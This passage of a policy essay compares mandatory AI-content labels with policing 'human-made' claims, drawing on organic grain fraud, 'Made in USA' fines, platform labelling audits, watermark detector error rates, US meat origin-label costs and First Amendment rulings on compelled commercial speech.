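A credit such as "Text: human. Illustrations: AI" helps a buyer only if it is true, and someone who wants to pass off AI work as human won't write an honest one. Under a labelling mandate, that person only has to omit the label. An enforcer then has to find the work among everything else without a label, show that AI made it and work out who should have labelled it. If the law polices only "human-made" claims, the same person has to make a false claim, usually in writing and under a seller's name. The enforcer can search for the words "human-made", knows whom to question and can demand the evidence that advertisers must already have.

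In the earlier hypothetical market of 1,000 items, half of them AI-made, a random check is equally likely to find a cheat under either regime. But an inspector checking everything would have to examine 550 unlabelled items under the mandate and only 110 human-made claims under the claims-only regime.

"Human-made" claims are easier to police partly because there are fewer of them. In that market, 490 of the 500 AI items carry no such claim and so break no rule, even if some are misleading fakes. A mandate can also narrow the search by putting duties on the companies that run AI generators. These companies are far fewer than their users and have less to gain from any particular lie.

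### Randy Constant's organic grain

Organic farming shows how hard it is to police a claim that buyers can't check, even with inspectors. In the US, all but the smallest producers need approval from a certifier accredited by the Department of Agriculture to sell food as organic. The certifier inspects each farm every year and checks its records of seeds, fields, harvests and sales. Each year it also takes samples from at least 5% of the operations it certifies and tests them for banned pesticides and other residues.

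Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, got around these checks for years. According to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*, one of his companies held genuine certificates to grow organic corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska. Another, an Iowa grain brokerage, sold grain labelled as organic. He admitted misleading customers from 2010 to 2017, according to *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa. The scheme involved at least $142,433,475 in grain sales, the vast majority of them fraudulent. Most of the losses came from grain Constant had bought from other farmers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2020).

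Livestock farmers bought the grain as feed and sold their meat, milk and eggs as organic. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* describes those products as virtually indistinguishable from conventional ones. Shoppers couldn't have noticed the fraud, and farmers who trusted their supplier unknowingly repeated his false claim.

The FBI and the department's inspector general investigated, and prosecutors charged Constant with wire fraud in December 2018. A judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison in August 2019. World Grain reports that three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him got 24, 20 and three months. A fifth man later got nearly two years.

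An inspector who visited Constant's certified land could have found real organic fields, because the fraud was selling more crops as organic than that land produced. Suppose a farm has 1,000 organic acres that yield 40 bushels of soybeans each. If it sells 200,000 bushels as organic, at least 160,000 came from somewhere else. Detecting this doesn't require testing the beans, but someone has to compare the farm's records with the broker's.

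The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule (USDA, 2023), fully implemented in March 2024, makes that comparison routine. At yearly inspections, certifiers must check that the quantities grown, bought and sold add up, and trace products back to their source. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule also requires certification for more businesses, including brokers and traders, and import certificates for all organic imports. IOAS's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule published* also lists unannounced inspections as a topic.

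About a year later, the official in charge of the organic programme said that up to 95% of incoming import certificates were valid (Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025)). That is progress with paperwork, but it doesn't show that 95% of the imported food was organic, since Constant had valid certificates too.

A certifier of human-made books could try a similar check on quantity. If an author registers 30 novels in a year, the certifier could reasonably ask how she wrote them, though some honest authors are very fast. But a novelist who uses a chatbot needs no accomplices, unlike Constant, whose suppliers each knew something that could convict him.

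### Fines for "Made in USA"

The FTC polices "Made in USA" claims without certifying anyone beforehand. It relies on the threat of fines, which can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Diaz Trade Law. If a similar rule covered "human-made" claims and counted each title as a violation, someone selling 20 falsely labelled books would risk a fine of over $1 million as well as an order to stop.

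The FTC brings few "Made in USA" cases. It resolved four in 2024 and announced three in April 2026, after the president ordered it to make them a priority, National Law Review reports. In one of the three, TouchTunes agreed to pay $625,000, according to Mon (2026) in *FTC Announces "Made in the USA" Sweep*. The company had assembled electronic dartboards in the US from many foreign parts. A shoe company agreed to pay $75,000 after claiming that its shoes were American "from heel-to-toe" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026), although the FTC said that some components came from the Dominican Republic and Brazil. A claim as vague as "crafted with human care" on a novel would be much harder for the FTC to disprove than one this specific.

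The penalties can also go beyond money. *Flagpole Company Hit with $2 Million FTC Judgment* describes an order requiring a seller to tell customers that the flags and flagpoles they bought weren't all or virtually all American-made, and to file compliance reports under penalty of perjury. Notifying customers would be especially useful for books, since readers rarely discover on their own that a "human-made" claim was false.

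The presidential order also asks the FTC to consider making online marketers verify origin claims, according to McGuireWoods' *As FTC Increases Enforcement of Made in USA Claims, Companies Should Prepare*. Amazon could already do part of this for books by comparing what self-publishing authors tell it about their AI use with what their listings tell readers. This would catch careless authors and those who mislead readers but tell Amazon the truth for fear of losing their accounts. It would miss authors who lie to both Amazon and readers.

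### How often AI labels reach people

Researchers can measure how often AI labels are missing by generating content themselves and tracking what happens to it. Before the EU's marking duty took effect, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators. They found machine-readable marks in images from 19 (38%) and visible labels on images from nine (18%). Five of those nine let users turn the label off. Most companies that ran their own models marked their images. Marks were missing mainly from apps built on other companies' models, and the researchers note that providers often want to sell images with no sign of AI.

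The situation had improved by September 2026, at least among well-known tools. The audit reported in *Drowning in AI Slop* used ten popular generators to make 17 realistic images and videos, and 15 of the files carried detectable machine-readable signals. The researchers then uploaded the files to social media, and within 24 hours the platforms had put AI labels on 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran similar tests before the EU and Californian laws applied. In autumn 2025, five platforms labelled only 169 of its 516 AI posts (Indicator). The table compares its first audit, from September 2025, with its second, from March 2026.

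| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The large rise on Instagram may not reflect better labelling, because the audits used different generators and Instagram received only 17 files in September. Results also depended heavily on which tool made the file. IPTC notes that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March but in September missed the one OpenAI video researchers uploaded.

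Test uploads come from people who want the label to appear, so the September researchers also collected public posts using keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump". Among 400 of these posts they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Only one of the 43 had a caption mentioning AI. Labels were more common on AI posts found through keywords such as "madewithai". The researchers suggest that people who openly mention AI may also be more willing to label their posts and leave the machine-readable signals in place, which is consistent with their incentives.

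The true share of missed deepfakes is probably higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI and may have missed the most convincing fakes. These figures don't measure lawbreaking, because the EU exempts private individuals and its law on large platforms recommends labels without strictly requiring them. Only about 8% of the unlabeled posts found with those keywords were deepfakes.

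A platform can also look for AI content without relying on the uploader or the generator. The music service Deezer uses its own detector to label albums that contain AI tracks. In April 2026 it counted nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of uploads, VICE reports. Detection works better against missing labels than appeals to honesty do, but the outcome depends on how often the detector is wrong.

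### Enforcement in China and the EU

In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of over 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls it the first major action disclosed since labels became compulsory. In April, the regulator punished three platforms for labelling violations, with measures including warnings and orders to fix the problems (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

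Platforms add labels to far more posts than they remove. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that six platforms took down 37,000 videos and labelled more than 600,000 in about a month. Those totals include staged marketing and dramatised scenes as well as AI content.

It is hard to tell how many people were penalized for a missing label alone. The February cases also involved invented stories and the impersonation of public figures. A later campaign removed 5.61 million items, but Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists its targets as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a man who posted an AI video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing. Police pursued the case over the false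 disaster and the panic it caused, and a small "AI-generated" label might not have prevented either.

No one can work out what share of AI content in China lacks a required label from the number of removals, either. China produced over 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua. Half a million removals could mean that nearly everyone complies or that the regulator misses nearly all violations.

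There is little EU enforcement to assess. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 50, but only eight member states had named a contact point to the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business report, gives that figure, citing the European Parliament's think tank. The Commission's first requests for information under its new AI powers, in September, concerned safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

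Platforms in the EU filed about 153 million statements on their decisions about "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) finds that they reported removing or demoting content more often than labelling it. The statements don't cover every label, so they can't show how common labels are, but they suggest that platforms often deal with harmful fakes by hiding them, whatever the law says about disclosure.

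### What a detector can prove

A detector either looks for a mark the generator added or judges whether the content resembles AI work. For text, the mark is a watermark in the choice of words. The model slightly favours words that a secret key picks out, and a detector with the same key checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). Google has used this method in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude models released after 2 August 2026.

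Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of the method on two open models. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked passages.

| Text | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 39% |
| Prose, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | 56–59% |
| Computer code | Little better than chance |

The detector would do better with an unedited chapter than with a product review because longer passages give it more to count. Google's and Anthropic's detectors may perform differently, but outsiders can't yet test them.

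Even a correct match doesn't prove that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic acknowledges that text written by a person and edited by Claude also carries the watermark, so a novelist who used Claude only to fix her commas could get the same result as someone who had it write a whole novel. If she disputes the result, she has to rely on the tool of the company that flagged her. Nemecek and colleagues want independent audits, published error rates and a way to challenge results without depending on the company alone.

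A negative result is weak evidence too, because marks can be lost or removed. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri's *Watermarking* (2026) adds that unmarked human writing can statistically resemble machine output, which limits how reliable any text detector can be.

Detectors that judge style have a worse record on fairness. In a 2023 study summarised by Elite Content Marketer, seven of them classified essays by American schoolchildren accurately but wrongly flagged 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. A single advertised accuracy figure would not have shown the difference between the two groups. Newer detectors may do better.

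Companies still struggle to recognise images made by their own AI generators. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI generators that were large enough for California's law to require a public detector. Seven didn't appear to have one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. People may be no better at recognising AI content. In the September audit, researchers studied 500 posts closely and judged five to be unclear or human-made that platforms had labelled as AI.

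Even a very accurate detector would lead to many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 works carry a human-made claim and 50 of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 90% of AI works and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 45 AI works and 19 human ones, so about 30% of the accusations would be false. If only ten of the 1,000 works were AI-made, it would flag nine of them and about 20 human works, and most of the accusations would be false.

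The same detector is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a work. In the first case, only five of the 936 unflagged works are AI-generated. A certifier could therefore use the detector to decide whom to question, but would do a lot of harm by rejecting every flagged work.

A mandate puts more people at risk of a false accusation, because the enforcer has to screen people who have claimed nothing. If checks wrongly flagged 2% of human work in the market from the start of this section, the mandate would lead to ten false accusations among the 500 unlabelled human items. Policing human-made claims would lead to two among the 100 honest claims, and those two makers would have chosen to make a claim that someone might check.

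### Drafts, source files and sworn statements

Drafts, layered image files, camera originals and an editor's emails show how someone made a work, which a detector can only infer from the finished product. Suppose a certifier asks all 64 makers in the example for such material. If 17 of the 19 innocent makers can produce it and five of the 45 cheats fake it, the certifier would reject 42 works, two of them human-made. Innocent makers would then be 5% of those punished, down from 30%.

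These figures are invented. The number of successful fakes could grow, since a chatbot can write a clumsy first draft as easily as a polished one. Dated copies that someone else has kept, such as chapters emailed to an editor over two years, are much better evidence than a folder of drafts on the author's computer. If an author has no drafts, a fair certifier would accept other evidence, such as an interview about the book.

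A sworn declaration is useful because it records exactly what the author said and makes lying an offence in itself, although it doesn't prove that a person wrote the book. If a former assistant later produces messages about the chatbot that wrote the middle chapters, the author can't claim she never promised anything. Similarly, Constant's conviction depended on what he had told his customers about the grain, and prosecutors didn't have to show that the eggs tasted different.

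### Who had to prove what

In some of the best-known disputes about AI in creative work, the maker had to answer to a private body or a registry, not a consumer regulator. Tor, for example, could rely on its contract when it withdrew the Ilona Andrews cover, and didn't need to show that the cover had misled any reader. In 2022, after registering a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, the US Copyright Office learned that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures, which Kashtanova hadn't disclosed to it. The Office found this out from Kashtanova's social media posts and didn't need a detector. It asked why it shouldn't cancel the registration, and in 2023 it issued a narrower one that excluded the images.

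People wrongly accused of using AI can find it much harder to get a hearing. In December 2022 a moderator of Reddit's largest art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting a picture that looked AI-generated. Moran offered to share the working files, but the moderator refused to believe the picture was human-made and said it looked so much like AI work that it wouldn't matter if Moran had painted it. No law applied, and the forum had no duty to look at the evidence.

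China treats some false accusations of AI use as offences. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man who said AI had generated a company's official video of a car drifting. Police treated his statement as a fabrication that damaged the company's reputation. A rule like this protects makers of real footage, but it could also deter people from voicing honest doubts, especially if they had to prove their suspicions.

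*Drowning in AI Slop* reports that YouTube creators can remove an AI label added by the platform's internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. Creators whose work is wrongly labelled can therefore remove the label without having to prove that they didn't use AI, but dishonest creators can also remove correct labels this way.

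## What each design costs and who pays

Catching missing labels and false claims takes records, inspections and audits, all of which cost money. Under a labelling mandate, everyone who uses AI pays, even if no buyer cares whether they used it. If only "human-made" claims are policed, the people who want to advertise their work that way pay, and an author who never mentions AI pays nothing.

Printing the label is usually cheap compared with supporting it. Sellers also have to keep records that back up the label and, where a supply chain handles both kinds of product, keep the two apart. Economists call the cost of keeping them apart a segregation cost. American meat illustrates these costs because the US first required origin labels and then made them voluntary.

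### From birth to the meat counter

Congress passed a law on country-of-origin labels in 2002, but the final rule for meat took effect only in March 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* explains that large grocers had to tell shoppers where beef and pork came from. Both American and foreign meat needed labels, so the law was closer to requiring labels on all content, human or AI, than to requiring them only on AI content.

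Only meat from an animal born, raised and slaughtered in the US could carry a plain American label. If a calf was born in Canada and fattened in Nebraska, its first owner had to document where it was born. Cattle often change hands two or three times before slaughter, and every later owner had to pass that information on. The slaughterhouse had to keep the meat apart from all-American meat or use a label naming both countries. The shop had to display the origin and keep records to support it.

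USDA's *Mandatory Country of Origin Labeling of Beef, Pork, Lamb, Chicken, Goat Meat* (2009) put the first-year cost for all the foods covered, including fish, fruit and vegetables, at $2.6 billion. Beef accounted for almost half.

| First-year cost | Beef | Pork |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers and ranchers | $305 million | $105 million |
| Packers, processors and wholesalers | $373 million | $101 million |
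| Retailers | $574 million | $93 million |
| Total | $1,252 million | $299 million |

Across all the foods, the average cost was $370 for a producer and $254,685 for a retail company. USDA expected businesses to recover these costs through slightly higher prices, so shoppers would pay for the labels whether or not they read them. It estimated that the lasting loss to the whole economy would be much lower than businesses' total compliance costs, at about $212 million in the tenth year, partly because some compliance spending is income for workers and suppliers.

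The law exempted restaurants and processed food, so only about 30% of American beef needed a label in the shop. But a rancher selling a calf can't know whether it will end up as a supermarket steak or a restaurant burger. USDA therefore assumed that nearly all ranchers would keep the records, and the exemptions saved them very little.

### The cost of keeping cattle apart

The label itself can be a small part of a labeling rule's cost. USDA's *Mandatory Country of Origin Labeling of Beef, Pork, Lamb, Chicken, Goat Meat* (2013) tightened an earlier rule by requiring labels to state where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered, and by banning packers from mixing meat of different origins under one label. The department's middle estimate for these changes was $123.3 million, with $32.8 million for new labels and $90.5 million for the ban on mixing.

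The cost of keeping products separate falls mainly on whichever kind is in the minority. Taylor and Tonsor (2013), in *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States*, cite industry estimates that the labelling law cost $1.50 a head for all-American cattle and $45.50 to $59 for cattle of mixed origin. A plant that buys only American cattle has nothing to separate, while one that also buys some Canadian cattle has to sort them, store the meat separately and perhaps run separate shifts, all for a small share of its output.

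The plant can avoid this by refusing Canadian cattle or paying less for them, which shifts part of the cost of the American labelling law to Canadian ranchers. Taylor and Tonsor cite research finding that the law widened the price gap between American and Canadian cattle by $6.04 per hundred pounds, or about $79 on a 1,300-pound animal.

Before the 2009 rule, many packers reportedly planned to put a label naming several countries on as much meat as possible, including meat that qualified for the all-American label. This was legal and cheaper because they didn't have to sort the meat, but it gave shoppers almost no information. USDA restricted the practice in 2009 and ended it in 2013, which made the labels more informative but raised the cost of sorting.

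### Whether shoppers responded

Supporters of the law expected shoppers to buy more meat, or pay more for it, once they could see that it was American. Earlier studies cited by Taylor and Tonsor estimated that demand for beef and pork would need to rise by 2% to 5% to offset the costs.

Taylor and Tonsor looked for a rise in demand in grocery checkout data from two years before the rule to two years after it. They compared beef, pork and chicken with turkey, which needed no label, and detected no change. They concluded that producers and consumers had probably both lost out.

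However, their data can't rule out a modest benefit. Their first model tests for a change in the monthly growth of demand, with a margin of error for beef of about two percentage points a month. A one-off 3% rise in demand, averaged over the two years after the rule, would add only about 0.1 points a month. The model would almost certainly not have detected a rise large enough to pay for the labels.

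Total sales are also a poor measure of how much the labels helped shoppers. Someone who switched from Canadian steak to American got what she wanted without buying more beef.

Later work at Kansas State University reached the same conclusion about demand. K-State Research and Extension (2015) describes a USDA-commissioned study that put the net economic cost in the billions, and in K-State Research and Extension (2019) Tonsor still saw no evidence that the law had raised demand. USDA told Congress that three economic analyses broadly agreed that costs rose and consumers saw no observable benefit. Two of the three were the department's own estimates for the 2009 and 2013 rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be. Food Safety News' *USDA* (2015) reports the cost as $2.6 billion a year, but the 2009 rule gave that figure for the first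 year only.

### Canada and Mexico object

Canada and Mexico challenged a US law on meat-origin labels at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid a country to treat imports less favourably than its own products. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that telling shoppers where meat comes from was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the US because the law put imported livestock at a disadvantage.

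The US responded with the 2013 rule. It survived a free-speech challenge in an American court, but its ban on mixing gave packers even more reason to avoid foreign cattle, and the US lost at the WTO again in May 2015. That December, arbitrators capped retaliation at US$781 million of trade a year for Canada and US$228 million for Mexico. Retaliatory tariffs could have hit American exporters who didn't sell beef.

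Congress repealed the origin-label requirement for beef and pork on 18 December 2015, three days before the WTO formally authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate. Lamb, chicken and fish still need origin labels. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Demand Factors Key to Measuring Trade Impacts of Country of Origin Labeling*, neither country retaliated, and a later estimate put the damage 27% below the WTO's figure for Canada and 19% below it for Mexico.

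The US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Agriculture, Agricultural Marketing Service* (2016) reports that USDA expected the repeal to save businesses up to $1.8 billion. The real saving was probably smaller, since companies had already paid to set up their systems and learned to run them more efficiently. Enforcing all the origin labels had cost the federal government only about $5 million a year. A mandate can therefore look cheap to legislators, because almost none of its cost appears in the government's budget.

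### "Product of USA" as a voluntary claim

After the repeal, packers could still voluntarily label beef "Product of USA", even if the animal was born, raised and slaughtered abroad, as long as a plant in the US processed the meat further. In a survey for USDA, 47% of respondents thought the claim meant that every step from birth to processing took place in the US. Only 16% chose the correct definition, and 21% weren't sure.

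This weakens one of the department's arguments for the repeal, that the lack of voluntary origin labels was evidence that shoppers wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost. A rancher with all-American cattle had little reason to pay for a claim that a competitor could make about imported beef, so the lack of labels may have been due more to the old definition than to what shoppers would pay.

USDA's *Voluntary Labeling of FSIS-Regulated Products With U.S.-Origin Claims* (2024) changed the definition of "Product of USA" to match what most people had assumed it meant. Since 1 January 2026, the label has required an animal born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the US. In foods with several ingredients, everything except spices and flavourings must also be American. Companies that can't meet this standard may make a narrower claim, such as "Sliced and packaged in the United States using imported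 pork". They need records to support their claims but don't need an outside certifier. The department reissued its instructions to inspectors for checking the labels (*USDA's Product of USA Rule Takes Effect*, 2025), but the inspectors visit only plants, not farms.

The department estimates that the new standard costs the industry $3.2 million a year, averaged over ten years. That includes $1.3 million for new labels, $1.1 million for records and $0.8 million for testing how shoppers react. A small business pays about $1,483 a year. Changing a label costs about $874 if the company was going to redesign the packet anyway and $5,043 if it wasn't, so giving companies plenty of notice is an easy way to make a labelling rule cheaper.

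The $1.8 billion figure for the mandate and the $3.2 million figure for the voluntary design cover different things, so they don't show that the voluntary design is 500 times cheaper. The $1.8 billion covers the start-up costs of a whole system, from ranches to shops. The $3.2 million covers only the extra cost of tightening a claim that some companies already made. It leaves out segregation because a company that finds segregation too expensive can drop the claim. The option to drop the claim does save money, since the businesses with the highest costs are the most likely to opt out.

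The saving leaves shoppers with less information. When the department drew up the standard, about 12% of meat, poultry and egg labels carried any claim of American origin, and some of those have had to be changed or removed. *Product of USA label gains steam* (Carrico, 2026) reports that ten meat and poultry companies added the label in mid-July. *Beef Companies Back Voluntary Product of USA Labels* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 30 businesses were using it by the end of November.

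The small price premium may explain why more haven't joined. The department found that ground beef with a US-only claim sold for about 10 cents a pound more than similar beef without one, although people in its survey had said they would pay $1.69 more. (Beef labelled as coming from the US and other countries had a larger premium, 16 cents, which doesn't fit well with a strong preference for American cattle.) If an animal yields 500 pounds of meat, a premium of 10 cents a pound brings in $50. That easily covers the $1.50 a head for a plant that buys only American cattle, but a plant that had to spend $45.50 to $59 a head on keeping animals apart would roughly break even or lose money. Shoppers might pay more now that the claim means what they thought it did.

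The mandate may return. *Trump eyes origin labels on imported beef* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the president ordered a review that could lead to compulsory labels. The Senate Agriculture Committee has since approved an amendment that would require them for beef. Martin describes a letter from independent beef processors who oppose this, arguing that shoppers willing to pay for American beef can already find it. They have a point about cost, but any that already use the voluntary label also have a commercial reason to object, because the label would no longer set their beef apart if all American beef had to carry it.

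### GM labels and organic certificates

In 2018 USDA estimated that the disclosure rule for bioengineered food would also cost the most at the start, with $569 million to $3.9 billion in the first year and $51 million to $117 million a year after that. The first-year range is wide partly because nobody knew how many manufacturers would have to investigate their ingredients to tell whether they needed a label.

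Farmers who want to call their produce organic pay for the certification themselves. It typically costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a year, depending on the certifier and the farm. A fee of $1,000 is 5% of sales for a farm that sells $20,000 of vegetables, but only 0.2% for one that sells $500,000. On the smaller farm, the person who grows the vegetables may also have to keep the records. US law exempts farms with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less from certification.

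Organic certification is somewhat unfair because only the farmers who avoid synthetic pesticides pay to prove how they farm. Human authors could fairly make the same complaint about a system that only polices "human-made" claims on books.

### Automatic marks and human decisions

Once a watermarking system works, marking each AI-generated file costs almost nothing. The supplier's main expenses are building or licensing the system, making the mark hard to remove, and running a detector. These are mostly fixed costs, so a large company can spread them over billions of files, while a start-up has to recover them from far fewer.

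A person may have to decide case by case whether a work made partly with AI needs a visible label. Suppose a news site publishes 100 items a day, and an editor paid $50 an hour spends five minutes on each, checking how the journalist used AI and whether the law requires a label. That takes more than eight hours a day and costs about $152,000 a year. If only ten items a day needed this check, it would cost about $15,000 a year, but someone would first have to identify those ten.

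A broad rule such as New York's is cheaper to apply than the EU's test of whether AI changed the "meaning, style or intent" of a work. An author who knows that a chatbot wrote some of her sentences doesn't need a lawyer to interpret the word "style". It saves money by putting the same label on very different books. Lawmakers faced the same choice over meat, where the cheapest label named every country.

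The EU's exception for reviewed text can also cost more than the label. If an editor takes half an hour to check an AI-written article properly, the review costs $25, while adding "AI-generated" costs almost nothing. A publisher that cares only about money will pay for the review if the label would lose it more than $25 in readers and advertising. The disclosure penalty, usually a drawback of labels, therefore also gives publishers a reason to employ editors.

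A mandate would also burden authors who don't use AI. A publisher that could be fined for a missing label would sensibly ask all its authors to declare how they worked, even though unlabeled books are presumed to be human-made. Some businesses asked USDA for a similar presumption, that unmarked cattle were American, so that only importers would need to track their animals. The department didn't adopt it, but it let ranchers sign statements based on looking at the animals for foreign marks.

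For books, the fees for human-made claims are low so far. If 629 of the 1,000 novels in a market had no detected AI text, and their authors paid the Authors Guild's $10 non-member fee for each one, the total would be $6,290. Auditing each book for three hours at $50 an hour would add $150 a book, or about $94,000 for all 629, not counting the time authors spend finding old drafts.

### When most work uses AI

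If nine in ten works used AI, a broad mandate would require labels on all of them, and most of those labels would only confirm what buyers already assumed. Makers would also have good reason to label everything, as the meat packers did. If a publisher could be fined for a missing label but not for an unnecessary one, it could print "may contain AI" on every book instead of asking each author. A human-written novel would then carry an AI notice unless its author paid to have it treated separately.

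Segregation costs would shift in the same direction. When few tools use AI, a writer can avoid it without trying. Once word processors, stock-picture libraries and translation services include it by default, she has to find older or specialised tools and check what her illustrator and copy-editor use. She would be like the Canadian rancher, whose cattle cost more to handle mainly because most other cattle were American.

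Whether a human-made claim stays affordable depends on how certifiers spend their money. In the earlier example, a believable claim was worth 40 cents a copy to a reader who thought few unlabelled novels were AI, and $1.60 to one who thought most were. Suppose the number of certified books falls from 10,000 to 1,000 as authors start using AI, and each author keeps the whole premium.

| Invented scheme | 10,000 books, premium of 40 cents | 1,000 books, premium of $1.60 |
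|---|---|---|
| Signed declarations, $200,000 a year for staff and lawyers | $20 a book, or 50 copies to break even | $200 a book, or 125 copies |
| Audits, $200 for each book | $200 a book, or 500 copies to break even | $200 a book, or 125 copies |

The declaration scheme becomes harder to afford because fewer authors share its fixed costs. Audits still cost the same per book, so the growing premium makes them easier to afford, unless extra cheating makes each audit take longer.

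The human share of the market can also fall without any human author giving up. If AI books account for most of the growth in self-publishing on Amazon, there may still be as many human authors to share the cost of a scheme, but their difficulty is selling enough copies to pay for it. An author with 10,000 readers can easily afford either scheme in the table. A first-time novelist who sells 60 copies could afford only the declaration, and only while thousands of other authors were also paying for it.

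## What US courts allow governments to require or forbid

Even if a state decides that the benefits of mandatory AI labels outweigh the burdens, a court could strike down the mandate, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Chen explains in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* that courts first used this principle to stop governments from forcing people to voice beliefs they don't hold, then extended it to truthful statements of fact. Policing "human-made" claims is much easier to defend than a labelling mandate because it doesn't compel anyone to speak, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising.

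### How strict a court will be

Courts give commercial speech, mainly advertising and product labels, less protection than news, art or political argument. They name two of the tests below after the Supreme Court cases that set them out.

| What the law does | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Bans false or inherently misleading commercial claims | No First Amendment protection | That the claims are false or misleading |
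| Makes sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell | *Zauderer* (1985) | A reasonable link to its aim, without an unjustified or undue burden |
| Restricts other commercial speech | *Central Hudson* (1980) | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without restricting more than it needs to |
| Compels non-commercial speech, or restricts it because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it |

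Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost wouldn't owe him a fee. The state said such ads had to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs buyers, so a seller has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts from them. Supporters of AI labels want courts to apply this reasoning rather than strict scrutiny, under which governments usually lose.

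### Vermont's blue dot

In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rBST, a synthetic hormone that makes cows produce more milk. The agency found milk from treated cows safe and not significantly different from other milk, so it concluded that it had no authority to require a label. Vermont still required milk from treated cows to carry a blue dot, and shops to post a sign explaining the dot and reporting the FDA's finding.

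Dairy companies sued, and in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, blocked Vermont's milk hormone labelling law. Vermont had not claimed that health or safety concerns prompted the law, and the majority concluded that the state was only satisfying consumers' curiosity, which wasn't enough to justify compelling even an accurate statement. According to *Milk hormone labelling law enjoined appellate court*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judges wanted a more substantial concern, such as health or safety.

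Judge Leval, dissenting in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*, thought the majority had ignored the evidence. Vermonters had told the state that they worried about cows' health, small farms, the manipulation of nature and the hormone's long-term effects on people. He didn't think the FDA's approval settled the question of long-term effects. Of 198 drugs that the agency approved between 1976 and 1985, 102 had serious risks that emerged only after approval. He also accused the dairies of invoking a right to speak to conceal something from their customers.

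Leval's last point is hard to answer if commercial speech deserves protection because it informs buyers. The majority worried that a state could otherwise make sellers disclose any fact about production that some shoppers wanted to know.

Rosenbaum and Taylor (1996) concluded in *Federal Appeals Court Finds State Food Labeling Law Unconstitutional* that states might no longer be able to regulate commercial speech merely to satisfy a "right to know". The Authors Guild and the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen use that phrase to argue for AI labels. If New York passed its book-labelling bill, a challenge in federal court would probably reach the Second Circuit. The state would do better to present evidence that unlabelled AI books mislead buyers than to rely on buyers' right to know.

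### Ohio's ban on "rbST free"

Dairies that avoided the hormone wanted to advertise that. FDA's *Interim Guidance on the Voluntary Labeling of Milk and Milk Products* (1994) advised states on keeping such claims honest. It said "bST-free" would be false because all milk contains the natural hormone. The agency worried that "rbST free" might suggest a difference in the milk itself, so it preferred "from cows not treated with rbST", which describes how farmers produced the milk.

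Even that wording could wrongly imply that the milk was safer or better, so the FDA recommended adding context. A dairy could state that "no significant difference has been shown" between the two kinds of milk, or give reasons for avoiding the hormone other than safety or quality. No test could tell the synthetic hormone from the natural one, so the FDA suggested that states require records to support the claims.

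In 2008 Ohio went further. It banned "rbST free" and similar claims outright, and it let dairies say their cows hadn't received the hormone only if they printed the FDA's finding right next to the claim. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Boggs* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down the ban but upheld most of the disclosure requirement.

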